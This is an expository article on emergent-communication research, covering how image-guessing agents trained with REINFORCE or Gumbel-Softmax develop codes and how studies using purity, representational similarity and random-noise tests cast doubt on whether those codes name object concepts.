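# Emergent Protocols That Encode Low-Level Input Features Instead of Intended Concepts

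## The image-naming game and what its symbols were expected to mean

Emergent communication is a field of machine-learning research in which neural networks develop a code to solve a task together. The symbols start out meaningless, and the networks' use of them is a by-product of learning the task. The usual test is a guessing game with pictures. One network, the sender, emits a symbol, and another, the receiver, uses it to pick one picture out of several. Networks learn this game easily, and researchers hoped that the symbols would work roughly like nouns, with one for dogs, say, and another for chairs. That hope weakened in 2018, when Bouchacourt and Baroni found, in *How agents see things*, that trained pairs could play almost as well on random noise.

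A symbol in such a game could depend on a concept, meaning a category a person would use for the object shown, such as "dog" or "chair". It could also depend on a low-level feature, meaning a property of the input numbers, such as brightness, colour or texture statistics, that a program can compute without recognising any object. The agents can win the game with either kind of protocol (the learned mapping from what the sender sees to the message it sends), but only the conceptual kind is likely to be much use outside the game. Baroni (2020), in *Rat big, cat eaten! Ideas for a useful deep-agent protolanguage*, imagines household robots that tell one another what is in the refrigerator or whether the water is boiling. Their inputs are continuous and noisy, and no two views of a rat are alike, so his first requirement is that their words sort such inputs into distinct classes.

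### The rules, and where they come from

The guessing game is called a referential game, and *It's About Time* (2023) describes such games as the most common framework for studying emergent communication. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025) still builds on the same setup. In the version most important to this history, each round starts with two images drawn at random, one as the target and the other as the distractor. The sender receives both images, with the target identified, and chooses a single symbol from a fixed vocabulary. The receiver gets the symbol and the same two images in random order, then picks one image. If it picks the target, both networks earn a reward of 1; otherwise both earn 0. Random guessing wins half the time.

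Other versions differ in ways that matter. Some use many distractors, which lowers the chance level (to about 0.8% with 128 candidates), and in many studies the sender sees only the target.

The game descends from the signalling games that the philosopher David Lewis described in his book *Convention* (1969). Lewis wanted to explain how words could have meaning by convention when nobody could have met to agree on them. Bertrand Russell had already mocked the idea of such a meeting, imagining "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders" settling on what to call a cow (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention*, 2007). In Lewis's model, a sender observes the state of the world and a receiver acts on it, with only a signal passing between them. Lepore and Stone's *David Lewis on Convention* describes his best-known example, the lanterns of Paul Revere's ride. The sexton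 of a Boston church hangs one lantern if the British are coming by land and two if by sea, and Revere prepares the matching defence. The reverse code would have worked equally well, as long as both men used it.

Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, describes the general form of this kind of game. With three states, three signals and three acts, and one correct act for each state, a perfect code pairs each state with its own signal and each signal with the right act. Any reshuffling of the signals gives another perfect code, so there are six, all with the same payoff. The players can also fail to reach a perfect code and settle into "pooling", where the sender ignores the state and the receiver ignores the signal, or into a partial version in which one signal covers two states.

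The picture game constrains meaning even less than Lewis's model, which starts with a list of states and leaves open only which signal goes with which. Photographs come with no such list. The reward depends only on whether the receiver pointed at the target, so the sender may divide up the possible image pairs in any way that lets the receiver find it. Lepore and Stone point out that even with two lanterns, the theory fixes meaning only coarsely, since one lantern could mean that the British are coming by land or could be an order to man the land defences. Similarly, a symbol in the picture game might mean "the dog" or "the brighter one", and the reward is identical whenever both rules pick out the same picture.

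In the philosophy paper *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) distinguish a signal's informational content from its functional content. Informational content is how far the signal changes the probabilities of states of the world, while functional content comes from the states that explain why sender and receiver keep using the signal as they do. A symbol that appears more often with dogs than with cars carries information about dogs, but dogs may not be the reason the code works.

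### How the networks see, and how they learn to signal

In these studies, a visual encoder turns each picture into a vector, or list of numbers, before either player network uses it. The encoder is typically a convolutional network, which passes the pixel values through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those in the layer below. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and late ones to larger patterns. If engineers have already trained the encoder to classify photographs, its last layer gives a score for each class, and the layer just before it gives a long vector that helps tell the classes apart. The players then learn a few layers of their own on top of such vectors.

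Training the players runs into a technical obstacle. Neural networks ordinarily learn by backpropagation, which works out how a small change in each internal weight would change the final error. Choosing one symbol out of a hundred is a jump, however, and a jump has no useful slope. One way round this is REINFORCE, a rule from reinforcement learning. If the sender picks symbol $s$ with probability $p_\theta(s)$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights, and the round earns reward $R$, then

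$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\left[R\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(s)\right].$$

After a win, the rule adjusts the weights so that the choice just made becomes more likely. The same rule trains the receiver's guess. The estimate is correct on average but very noisy, so learning is slow. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward so far, reduces the noise and also makes the choices in a lost round less likely.

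Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, offered a smooth substitute. Their method adds random noise $g_i$ to the log-probability of each symbol and computes

$$y_i = \frac{\exp\left((\log \pi_i + g_i)/\tau\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left((\log \pi_j + g_j)/\tau\right)},$$

where $\pi_i$ is the probability of symbol $i$ and $\tau$ is a "temperature". At high temperature the result is a blend of all the symbols. As the temperature approaches zero, it becomes a clean choice of one. Since the blend is smooth, backpropagation can run from the receiver's error right through the message into the sender. Low temperatures make the gradients noisy again, so training usually starts high and cools. Serhii Havrylov and Ivan Titov trained their agents this way in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (2017), with many distractors and messages of several symbols.

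Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) argue in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* that two networks joined by a continuous vector are in effect one large network, in which each half has access to the other's internal states. A discrete channel makes them two separate agents and gives researchers symbols they can try to match to words. But with both REINFORCE and Gumbel-Softmax, the only training signal is whether the guess succeeds.

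### The 2016 pilot

The group that made this game popular saw early evidence that agents could play it without naming objects. In *Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning*, Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni (2016) ran pilot experiments on regions cut from photographs, pictures of 100 kinds of object, and simple geometric shapes. The agents learned to play after about 16,000 examples. As a sanity check, the researchers cut the vocabulary to two symbols, and the agents still came close to solving the game, which they could not have done with two ordinary nouns. The sender's weights suggested that it was comparing individual numbers in the two images' vectors, for instance sending symbol 1 if the third number was larger in the target's vector than in the distractor's. The researchers called this "cheating", in quotation marks, but added that it was the most efficient strategy with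 two symbols.

They also devised a check for this. If "red" picks out an object X beside Y, then "red" should not pick out Z beside X, because X is red too. They called a symbol referentially inconsistent if the sender used it both when an image was the target and when the same image was the distractor. With two symbols available, every symbol was inconsistent on all three datasets, and with 100 available, between 0 and 5% were. The drop is only partly reassuring, because a larger vocabulary also makes such overlaps rarer by chance. They also noted that inconsistency isn't necessarily a flaw, since "the smiling one" can describe the Mona Lisa when she is next to someone frowning, but the other person when she is next to someone grinning. They concluded that agents could learn efficient codes, but that those codes might not match the semantics of natural language, and future work would have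 to tie them to it.

### 463 concepts and a hundred symbols

Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016) followed within the year with a larger study, *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, which later papers usually cite as 2017, the year it was presented at a conference. They took 463 everyday concepts such as *cat*, *apple* and *car*, which psychologists had already sorted into 20 broader categories such as *animal* and *vehicle*, and sampled 100 pictures of each concept from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The two pictures in each round came from different concepts. The visual encoder was VGG, a convolutional network already trained to classify images, and the agents received either its final 1,000 class scores or the 4,096 numbers from the layer before. These inputs were already rich in information about categories, so an agent had little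 left to learn in order to name the object.

The study compared two senders. The "agnostic" sender is a generic network that takes the target and distractor vectors, always in that order, and computes a score for each symbol. The "informed" sender has a built-in tendency to combine the two images one dimension at a time, using small filters that look at the same position in both vectors. In principle, the agnostic sender could compute anything the informed one does, but the informed sender starts closer to a solution that combines the images by dimension. The receiver maps the two images and the symbol into a common space and favours the image closer to the symbol. Vocabularies held 10 or 100 symbols, and all training used REINFORCE.

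Every combination worked, with success after 50,000 training iterations at 100% for the informed sender and 99% for the agnostic one. The agnostic sender used only two symbols regardless of vocabulary size, while the informed sender used all 10 symbols of a small vocabulary and 38 or 58 of a large one, depending on which VGG layer supplied the vectors. To rule out that these symbols were synonyms, Lazaridou and colleagues tabulated which symbols went with which image pairs. They found about 50 independent patterns, far more than a two-way code with synonyms would give.

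To find out whether the symbols tracked meaning, they used a measure called purity. It takes a set of items that someone has grouped, finds the most common category in each group, and counts the proportion of items that belong to the majority category of their own group:

$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \max_j |\omega_k \cap c_j|,$$

with $N$ items, groups $\omega_k$ and categories $c_j$. Suppose that a sender uses symbol A for six objects, five of them mammals; symbol B for six, four of them vehicles; and symbol C for five, three of them fruits. Purity is then (5 + 4 + 3)/17, or 71%. These are the numbers of the worked example in Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of clustering*, which also warns that purity rises with the number of groups and reaches 100% when each item has a group to itself. A raw score therefore means little without a baseline. Lazaridou and colleagues assigned each object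 the symbol that the sender used most often when that object was the target, computed purity against the 20 broad categories, and compared it with the purity of randomly shuffled assignments.

Purity was 32 to 46% with the informed sender and 19 to 21% with the agnostic sender. The reported excess over chance ranged from 15 to 27 percentage points, and all the values were statistically significant. Even the two-symbol code seemed to divide objects roughly into living and non-living, which intrigued the researchers because some psychologists regard that division as the most basic in human semantic memory.

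It is less clear how much this shows about meaning. Using only each object's most frequent symbol hides how often the sender used other symbols for it, for instance beside a different distractor. The excess figures for the agnostic sender are also hard to reconcile with the definition. Purity counts only the most common category in each group, so with two groups, a purity of 21% means the largest category holds at least 10.5% of the objects. Shuffling cannot lower purity below that category's share, so the excess could be at most about 10.5 points, but the reported figure is 15.

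### Different pictures of the same things

Lazaridou and colleagues called their evidence of meaningful symbols tentative at this stage, and they changed the game to push the agents toward concepts. They reasoned from game theory that players can coordinate only on common knowledge, meaning facts that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on. *Minimal Requirements for the Emergence of Learned Signaling* recounts that common knowledge was also central to Lewis's account. When both agents see the same two photographs, they can base a code on any detail in them. The researchers therefore gave the agents different photographs of the same two concepts. If the target is a dog, the sender might see a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier. On this argument, the agents then still share the kind of object but no longer share the brightness of a particular picture.

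The agents could still play the different-image game. The table compares their results with those from the original same-image game for the four configurations that appear in both, all with the 4,096-number vectors. The figures in brackets are percentage points above chance.

| Sender, vocabulary size | Same images: symbols used | Success | Purity | Different images: symbols used | Success | Purity |
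|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed, 100 | 38 | 100% | 41% (23) | 43 | 100% | 45% (21) |
| Informed, 10 | 10 | 100% | 32% (17) | 10 | 100% | 37% (19) |
| Agnostic, 100 | 2 | 99% | 19% (15) | 2 | 92% | 23% (7) |
| Agnostic, 10 | 2 | 99% | 21% (15) | 3 | 98% | 28% (12) |

Lazaridou and colleagues reported the small increase in purity they had expected, and raw purity did rise in every row, from 41 to 45% in the main configuration. But the excess over chance fell in three of the four rows and rose by two points in the other. Leaving aside the doubtful agnostic figures, the informed sender's excess fell two points with one vocabulary and rose two with the other, which is close to no change. The common-knowledge argument also has a gap, because two different photographs of dolphins are both likely to be mostly blue.

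To tie the symbols to human words more directly, a final experiment had the sender alternate between playing the game and an ordinary labelling task with 100 object names, using the same internal layer for both. The sender then used 88 symbols, and purity rose to 70%, 37 points above chance. When the target belonged to one of the named classes, the sender produced exactly the right name 47% of the time, against 1% by chance. The researchers also showed people the sender's words for pairs from another set of photographs, most of which contained none of the named objects, and people picked the right image 68% of the time. For example, the sender produced "dolphin" for a stretch of sea, and all ten participants picked the right image. This is by far the study's best evidence that the symbols stood for concepts, but the designers had supplied those concepts through the labelling task.

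In their discussion, Lazaridou and colleagues wrote that the results "suggest" that symbols in this setup capture "general conceptual properties of the objects depicted", as opposed to low-level visual ones. *ReferentialGym* (2020), a software framework for such games, drops the hedge and quotes the sentence as something the study "shows". In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur and colleagues (2017) found that most of the codes their agents invented in a different reference game earned near-perfect reward but were not interpretable. By 2020, Lazaridou and Baroni themselves described the evidence for words like "dog" or "animal" in the original game as mixed.

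The purity scores could not show whether the agents were naming the objects or exploiting numbers that happened to vary with them, because objects of the same category tend to look alike. Animals share textures and backgrounds, as do vehicles, and VGG gives similar pictures similar vectors. A sender that responded only to some numerical property of those vectors would therefore also tend to use the same symbols for animals, and its purity would also be above chance.

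## The 2018 experiment: agents that communicate about random noise

Bouchacourt and Baroni examined the vectors inside the two agents to see what each agent does with a picture before any symbol passes between them, whereas purity scores depend only on which symbols a sender uses. They rebuilt the same-image and different-image games of Lazaridou and colleagues, keeping the 463 concepts, the VGG encoder, the informed sender and training by REINFORCE. Their main results use 100 symbols and the 4,096-dimensional VGG vectors. They saw the same patterns with vocabularies of 2 to 1,000 symbols, and very similar results with VGG's 1,000 class scores.

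They also repeated each game far more often, training 100 pairs of agents per game, each from a different random seed (the number that fixes the starting weights and the random draws during training). A pair counted as successful if it won at least 80% of its validation games. In the same-image game, 96 of the 100 pairs succeeded. In the different-image game, only 19 did, so the findings about successful agents in that game describe a minority of runs. Lazaridou and colleagues had reported 100% success there with the same kind of sender, and Bouchacourt and Baroni do not explain the gap.

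Each agent first multiplies the VGG vector by learned weights to get a shorter vector, 50 numbers long in the original design. VGG's vectors already group pictures by kind, and the two pictures in a round show different concepts, so an agent that preserved VGG's arrangement would have enough information to win. Bouchacourt and Baroni predicted that during training the sender's and receiver's vectors would grow more similar to each other and to the input. The vectors did grow more similar to each other, but not to the input.

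### The RSA score

They could not compare the vectors directly, because a list of 4,096 numbers and a list of 50 have no matching positions. Neuroscientists have the same problem comparing a brain region with a computer model. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes the usual solution. Researchers measure the distances between each system's responses to a shared set of stimuli, then compare one system's distances with the other's.

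Bouchacourt and Baroni's version has two steps. For each system, they compute the cosine similarity of every pair of items,

$$s_{ij} = \frac{r_i \cdot r_j}{\lVert r_i\rVert\,\lVert r_j\rVert},$$

where $r_i$ is the system's vector for item $i$. The result is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The RSA score is then the Spearman correlation between two systems' lists of similarities, which depends only on how each list ranks the pairs.

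Suppose there are four photographs, two of dogs and two of chairs, and dog A and chair A both have a white background. The six possible pairs have the invented similarities below, with ranks in brackets.

| Pair | Input | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog A, dog B | 0.9 (1) | 0.5 (3) | 0.6 (2) |
| Chair A, chair B | 0.8 (2) | 0.6 (2) | 0.5 (3) |
| Dog B, chair A | 0.4 (3) | 0.3 (5) | 0.3 (5) |
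| Dog A, chair A | 0.3 (4) | 0.8 (1) | 0.8 (1) |
| Dog A, chair B | 0.2 (5) | 0.2 (6) | 0.2 (6) |
| Dog B, chair B | 0.1 (6) | 0.4 (4) | 0.4 (4) |

With no ties, the Spearman correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d$ is the difference between a pair's two ranks and $n$ is the number of pairs. Between sender and input, the squared differences add up to 22, so the score is 1 − 132/210, or 0.37. Between sender and receiver they add up to only 2, which gives 0.94. These two agents agree closely with each other, but the pair they both find most alike is the dog and the chair with the white background.

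The real calculation used 4,610 photographs that the agents had not seen in training, ten for each of 461 concepts. These photographs form about 10.6 million pairs.

### Agreement between the agents, drift from the input

The scores at the end of training, averaged over the runs in each row, were as follows.

| Game and outcome | Runs | Sender–receiver | Sender–input | Receiver–input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
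| Same images, successful | 96 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Same images, failed | 4 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Different images, successful | 19 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Different images, failed | 81 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

Successful same-image agents developed almost identical similarity structures, which only weakly resembled the input's. Bouchacourt and Baroni also tracked the best same-image pair through training. All three scores started above zero, which they attributed to the agents' similar design and to the fact that even an untrained network preserves some of its input's structure. Over the first few hundred games, the sender moved closer to the input but the receiver did not. The agents then moved closer to each other and away from the structure of the VGG input. Bouchacourt and Baroni concluded that the agents seem to have to drift from the input to communicate. They compared this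 to a "conceptual pact", a term from dialogue research for how two speakers settle on a shared way of referring to something.

The failed same-image runs fit that conclusion, since they stayed closer to the input, but there were only four of them. In the different-image game, the agents in the 81 failed runs ended slightly further from the input than the successful ones, so drift was not associated with success there. Agreement between the agents was not enough to win either, since the failed pairs still scored 0.74 with each other.

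Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024) replicated the drift in *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*. They trained agents on everyday photographs with a much newer encoder, DINOv2, and again found that agreement between the agents rose while agreement with the input fell. They saw the same trends with two other encoders, and at every combination of vocabulary size and message length they tried. Their sender saw only the target, so the drift does not depend on a sender that sees both pictures.

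It's harder to say what a score of 0.33 implies about concepts, because RSA gives most weight to whatever varies most in a set of vectors, and that may not be what matters most to the task. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a small network trained to report two properties of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. Both counted equally in the task, but the easy one explained over 50% of the variance in the layer before the output and the hard one only about 5%. Networks trained on the hard property alone did not look particularly similar to one another. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports a related case, in which two networks that both compute whether a sum is odd or even look less similar to each other than to a network that computes something simpler. An agent could therefore keep usable information about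 dogs and chairs in a few low-variance directions and still score poorly against the input. Likewise, the 0.98 could come from a few dominant directions that the agents share.

### Had the agents merely stopped telling dogs apart?

The drift might have had a harmless cause. The game never requires an agent to distinguish one dog from another, so training might teach it to treat all dogs alike. That would change the similarity lists and lower the RSA score with the input, even though the agent would have become more conceptual. People also become less sensitive to differences within a category, which psychologists call categorical perception.

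Bouchacourt and Baroni tested this explanation. If it were right, two pictures of the same concept should be more alike in the agents' vectors than in VGG's. They measured how many standard deviations the average similarity of same-concept pairs was above that of all pairs. The result was 1.94 in the input, 0.57 in the successful same-image senders, and 1.07 in the different-image senders. Same-concept pictures were less alike by this measure in the agents' vectors than in the input, which is the opposite of what categorical perception predicts.

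They also picked out the image pairs whose similarity changed most. Two photographs of avocados that look alike had a similarity of 0.82 in the input, but −0.27 in the sender's vectors and −0.59 in the receiver's. The similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 in the input to 0.94 for the sender and 0.95 for the receiver. These are extreme cases, but it's hard to think of a concept that covers the cabin and the telephone and leaves out one of the avocados.

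The averages are less extreme. The figure of 0.57 is above zero, so pictures of the same concept were still more alike than pictures chosen at random. For broader classes, such as mammals and furniture, same-class similarity fell from 0.61 in the input to 0.30 in the same-image game, but rose to 0.75 in the different-image game, where the agents grouped broad kinds of object slightly more tightly than VGG did, even though they spread out the individual concepts within them. Bouchacourt and Baroni reported this as the more encouraging result, but most later accounts omit it.

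### Playing on noise

By this point, Bouchacourt and Baroni conjectured that the agents were comparing low-level properties of the two images. As an extreme test, they took trained agents and replaced the pictures with random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Agents that relied on recognising objects such as dogs and chairs should have failed, while agents that compared low-level properties might have performed almost as well as before.

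They tested the best pair from each game on both kinds of picture game and on noise. Each figure below is the percentage of games won, averaged over ten test runs. Guessing would win 50%.

| Trained on | Same-image test | Different-image test | Noise test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same images | 100 | 72 | 95 |
| Different images | 98 | 83 | 87 |

The top row is the strongest evidence that the agents' symbols were not names for objects. Agents trained on shared photographs won 95% of their games on noise, but only 72% when the sender and receiver saw different photographs of the same two concepts. If the symbols had named objects, the agents should have done far better with two different pictures of a beaver than with random noise.

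The different-image agents also did better on noise (87%) than at the game they had trained for (83%), but the same-image test is the fairer comparison because, as the noise test is described, both agents received the same two vectors. Compared with the same-image test, accuracy on noise was 5 percentage points lower for the same-image agents and 11 points lower for the different-image agents. The different-image agents may have depended somewhat more on the structure of real photographs, though one pair from each game is only weak evidence. The table also omits the other successful seeds, and the different-image pair was the best from 100 seeds, 81 of which had failed.

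Bouchacourt and Baroni hoped that future work would produce more natural word meanings by keeping the agents' vectors faithful to the input. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tried this. They added a penalty to the training objective,

$$L_{\text{RSA}} = (1-\rho_{S/R}) + (1-\rho_{S/I}) + (1-\rho_{R/I}),$$

where $S$, $R$ and $I$ stand for sender, receiver and input. The penalty grows whenever any of the three RSA scores falls below 1. It worked as intended, in that both agents stayed close to the input throughout training and communicated as well as before. But they still played above chance on noise. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest, tentatively, that part of the reason is that the penalty made the two agents agree more on noise as well, with a score of 0.54 instead of 0.43. Whatever the reason, drift from the input and success on noise are separate findings, and removing the first leaves the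 second in place.

### The swap test

Bouchacourt and Baroni next asked whether a symbol described the target alone or in relation to its distractor. They drew 1,000 pairs of noise vectors and showed each pair to the sender twice, with a different vector as the target each time. In both games, the sender's most probable symbol changed when the target did for more than 99% of the pairs. They took this as a sign that the agents were comparing the two inputs.

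The result fits that reading, but a sender that ignored the distractor could produce nearly the same figure. The corresponding sender in the original study used 38 symbols. If a sender gave each vector a fixed name from a set of that size and used all the names equally often, two random vectors would have different names 37 times out of 38, or about 97% of the time. With all 100 symbols in equal use, the figure would be 99%.

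Success at the game also forces the figure up. If the sender emits the same symbol whichever vector is the target, the receiver can only guess, and wins half the time. So if the symbol stays the same for a fraction $q$ of pairs, the agents can win at most

$$(1-q) + \frac{q}{2} = 1 - \frac{q}{2}$$

of their games. (This is approximate, because the agents sample their choices and do not always take the likeliest one.) The same-image agents won 95% of the time on noise, so $q$ could be at most about 10%, and the symbol had to change for some 90% of pairs under any code at all. For the different-image agents, at 87%, the minimum is 74%.

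One could separate the two possibilities by keeping the target fixed and changing the distractor. If the symbol then changed, it could not be a name for the target alone. Bouchacourt and Baroni report no such test, but their remark about vocabulary size is better evidence than the swap test that the sender compares the two vectors. A sender that had only two symbols and ignored the distractor would give both vectors the same name at least half the time, so it could win at most 75% of its games. If "the same patterns" with two symbols include success near 100%, the sender must have used the distractor.

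### Noise in place of features or in place of pixels

Later accounts tend to describe the noise as a picture. Mihai and Hare (2021), in *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games*, refer to "images made up of random noise". Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues (2023), in *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks*, use the test to check whether agents rely on "pixel-level image features". Baroni co-authored both that paper and the 2018 paper, which itself uses the term "pseudo-images".

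The details of the 2018 paper, however, suggest that the noise went directly to the agents in place of VGG's output, rather than through VGG as pixels. The agents never received pixels in that study. Their input was the 4,096 numbers that VGG had computed from each photograph. Bouchacourt and Baroni describe the test inputs as "random noise vectors" and explain in a footnote that they divided each one by its length, as they had done with the inputs during training, so trying noise of different variances would have had no effect. This makes sense if the vectors went straight to the agents, because doubling every number and then dividing by the length gives back the same vector. The remark would be odd if the noise were pixels, because the training inputs it refers to were VGG vectors. The paper prints two of the noise vectors as pictures, but 4,096 numbers exactly fill a 64-by-64 square, so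 the pictures are compatible with either reading.

Success means something different for pixel noise than for feature noise. Pixel noise has to pass through the encoder first, and an encoder trained to recognise objects may give much the same vector for every patch of static, because all static has the same texture and none of it contains an object. The agents would then have almost nothing to tell the candidates apart. Feature noise avoids this problem because two random vectors of 4,096 numbers are nearly at right angles to each other, so almost any rule for comparing them will find a difference.

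Feature noise also has some conceptual content. VGG's last layer computes its score for a dog breed as a weighted sum of these same 4,096 numbers, so a random vector also gets a dog score, by chance. A sender could use one symbol when the target had the higher dog score and another when the distractor did. If the receiver followed the same rule, the pair would win on random vectors almost every time, even though a dog score is about as high-level as any property VGG computes. Success on feature noise therefore shows that a code works without any object present, but not that it depends on brightness or texture.

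For this reason, the idea that the agents relied on low-level features remains a conjecture, as it was when Bouchacourt and Baroni introduced it. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the 2018 agents may have focused on features such as pixel intensities, but the agents could have used these only to the extent that VGG's second-to-last layer preserved information about them.

A later experiment bears on this difference but does not isolate it. In *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021) ran the noise test on 224-by-224-pixel images, drawing every pixel value from a standard normal distribution. The paper's appendix reports that the informed sender, now placed behind a pretrained ResNet-50 encoder, scored 0.8% with 127 distractors, which is chance level. A similar sender had coped with noise in 2018, so this failure is what one would expect if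 the 2018 noise bypassed the encoder and the 2021 noise did not. However, the new agents also faced 127 distractors instead of one, and won only 31% of their games on real photographs, so they may have failed for other reasons. The appendix treats the two noise tests as the same test and leaves the discrepancy to future work. Testing one trained pair of agents on both kinds of noise would largely settle whether the encoder explains the discrepancy.

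### Were the concepts absent?

Facebook, where Bouchacourt and Baroni worked, said in its summary of the study that the agents "extracted no concept-level information". The paper says that the noise result "suggests" this, but the evidence is weaker than either statement implies.

The 72% in the table is evidence against this. When the same-image agents played the different-image game, the sender and receiver saw different photographs of the same kind of thing, such as two beavers or two bayonets. The photographs shared only what such pictures have in common in VGG's vectors. Agents whose code carried no information about category, or about anything that varies with category, would have won 50% of the time. The different-image agents won 83% under the same conditions, and their vectors also grouped mammals with mammals more tightly than the input did.

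A more direct check would have been to train a simple classifier to identify the concept from an agent's 50 numbers. If it did well on new photographs, those numbers contained information about the concept, whatever the RSA score. Bouchacourt and Baroni report no such classifier. Their measurements are strong evidence that the agents' similarity structure was not organised around the 463 concepts, and that the best pairs could communicate without any objects to name. But we can't tell from these measurements whether the agents had discarded the concepts or kept them and won by other means.

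## How agents can win without naming the object

Agents can win the game without concepts in at least two ways. With a comparison code, the symbol indicates how the target differs from the distractor, for instance that the target has the higher score on some measure. With a hash code, the sender gives each picture a symbol by an arbitrary but repeatable rule, and the receiver applies the same rule to every candidate and looks for a match. The sender needs to see the distractor to use a comparison code, but not to use a hash code. (The worked calculations for both codes are illustrations and do not come from the papers.)

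### Comparison codes

The simplest comparison code needs only a list of weights $w$ that both agents share. The weights turn a picture's vector $x$ into a single score, $w \cdot x$. The sender emits symbol A if the target has the higher score and B if the distractor does. Suppose the weights are (1, −2, 0), the target is (3, 1, 5) and the distractor is (2, 2, 0). The target scores 1 and the distractor −2, so the sender emits A. The receiver doesn't know which picture is the target, but it computes the same two scores and, having received A, picks the picture with the higher one.

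This works for any two inputs with different scores, and two random noise vectors almost never tie. The weights can be random, as long as both agents have the same or nearly the same ones. If the agents' weight vectors are $\theta$ degrees apart, they rank two noise vectors the same way with probability $1 - \theta/180$, because the difference between two noise vectors is equally likely to point in any direction. Bouchacourt and Baroni's same-image agents won 95% of their games on noise. If they were making a single such comparison, their weight vectors would have been about 9 degrees apart. The different-image agents won 87%, which would correspond to an angle of about 23 degrees.

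A two-symbol code that describes only the target does much worse. As in the swap test, the receiver can only guess when both pictures get the same symbol. With $K$ symbols this happens in at least $1/K$ of the rounds, so accuracy cannot exceed $1 - 1/(2K)$, or 75% for two symbols. In the original same-image game the two pictures always showed different concepts, but even the best split of the 463 concepts into two groups raises this limit only to 75.05%.

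A code that describes only the target can win at most 75% of games with two symbols and about 83% with three. The agnostic sender of Lazaridou and colleagues won 99% with two, so it must have been using the distractor. This could be inferred from the published table before anyone tested the agents on noise. The same sender also exceeded these limits in the different-image game, winning 92% with two symbols in one configuration and 98% with three in another, so it was still comparing the target with the distractor. Using different photographs only requires the agents to compare something that stays fairly stable across pictures of, for example, a beaver.

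A comparison code can also look like a set of categories. Suppose animals tend to score high on $w$, and a beaver outscores 80% of the other objects. The sender will then use A in about 80% of the rounds where the beaver is the target. Since the purity score uses only each object's most frequent symbol, the beaver would count as an A object, along with most other animals. The two symbols would seem to mean "living" and "non-living", which is how Lazaridou and colleagues read them. But when both pictures show animals, the sender still has to use A for one and B for the other for the agents to win.

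Bouchacourt and Baroni concluded that the agents relied on "inscrutable low-level relational properties". The symbol counts are good evidence that the properties are relational, at least for the agnostic sender. But they don't show whether the properties are low-level, because $w \cdot x$ could measure how doglike an image is as easily as how bright it is.

### Hash codes

In many versions of the game, the sender sees only the target and has nothing to compare it with. *Avoiding hashing and encouraging visual semantics in referential emergent language games* (Mihai and Hare, 2019) pointed out that agents can then communicate hash codes, which it called "very clearly an optimal (if very unhuman) way" to play. The term comes from computing, where a hash function turns a file into a short string that identifies it without describing it.

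A network could compute such a code with, say, 11 weight vectors instead of one. Each vector gives a score, and the sender writes 1 if the score is above zero and 0 if it is below. The result is one of $2^{11}$ = 2,048 strings of 11 digits. The receiver computes the string for every candidate and chooses the candidate whose string matches the sender's, guessing if several match.

The success rate depends on how often candidates share a string. Suppose there are $n$ candidates, drawn independently, and $K$ equally common symbols (counting each string as one symbol). Imagine playing $n$ rounds with the same candidates, so that each is the target once. If three candidates share a symbol, the receiver guesses among them in three rounds and wins one on average. Each distinct symbol present among the candidates therefore contributes one expected win, and the success rate is the expected number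 of distinct symbols divided by $n$. A given symbol is absent from all $n$ candidates with probability $(1-1/K)^n$, so the expected number of distinct symbols is $K(1-(1-1/K)^n)$ and

$$\text{success} = \frac{1-(1-1/K)^n}{n/K}.$$

For two candidates this reduces to the $1 - 1/(2K)$ above. Some values are:

| Equally common symbols | 2 candidates | 128 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 1.6% |
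| 10 | 95% | 7.8% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 99.95% | 94% |
| 2,048 | 99.98% | 97% |

The formula depends on the number of symbols but not on their meaning. Agents with a perfect name for each of 1,000 equally common categories would win 94% of games with 128 candidates, while agents using an arbitrary hash with 2,048 possible values would win 97%. Accuracy alone therefore can't show whether agents are naming the categories.

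Agents can win more often than class names alone would allow. Mihai and Hare trained agents on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 127 distractors and messages of up to five symbols from a vocabulary of 100. A perfect code for the ten classes would win 7.8% of these games, but their agents won 88 to 95%, so the messages must have carried much more than the class. The extra information need not have been a hash of low-level features, though. A person playing this game would also say more than "car", perhaps "a yellow car front-on", to use Mihai and Hare's example.

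Mihai and Hare looked at how the receiver ranked all 128 images. If the message means "car", other cars should rank near the top. They calculated that images of the target's class would have an average rank of 59.5 under almost ideal hashing, and between 6.5 and 7 if the code fully captured the object. For agents that learned everything from the game, including how to see, the average was 54. Those agents also had an average of 1.53 images of the target's class in the top five. Mihai and Hare put the hashing figure for that measure at 1.0, but it is 1.4 if the target comes first and the other four places go to random images from ten equal classes. With that correction, both measures put these agents close to hashing. *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication* (2025) similarly reports that the protocol of another set of agents trained to discriminate between images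 did not appear to encode the class of each image.

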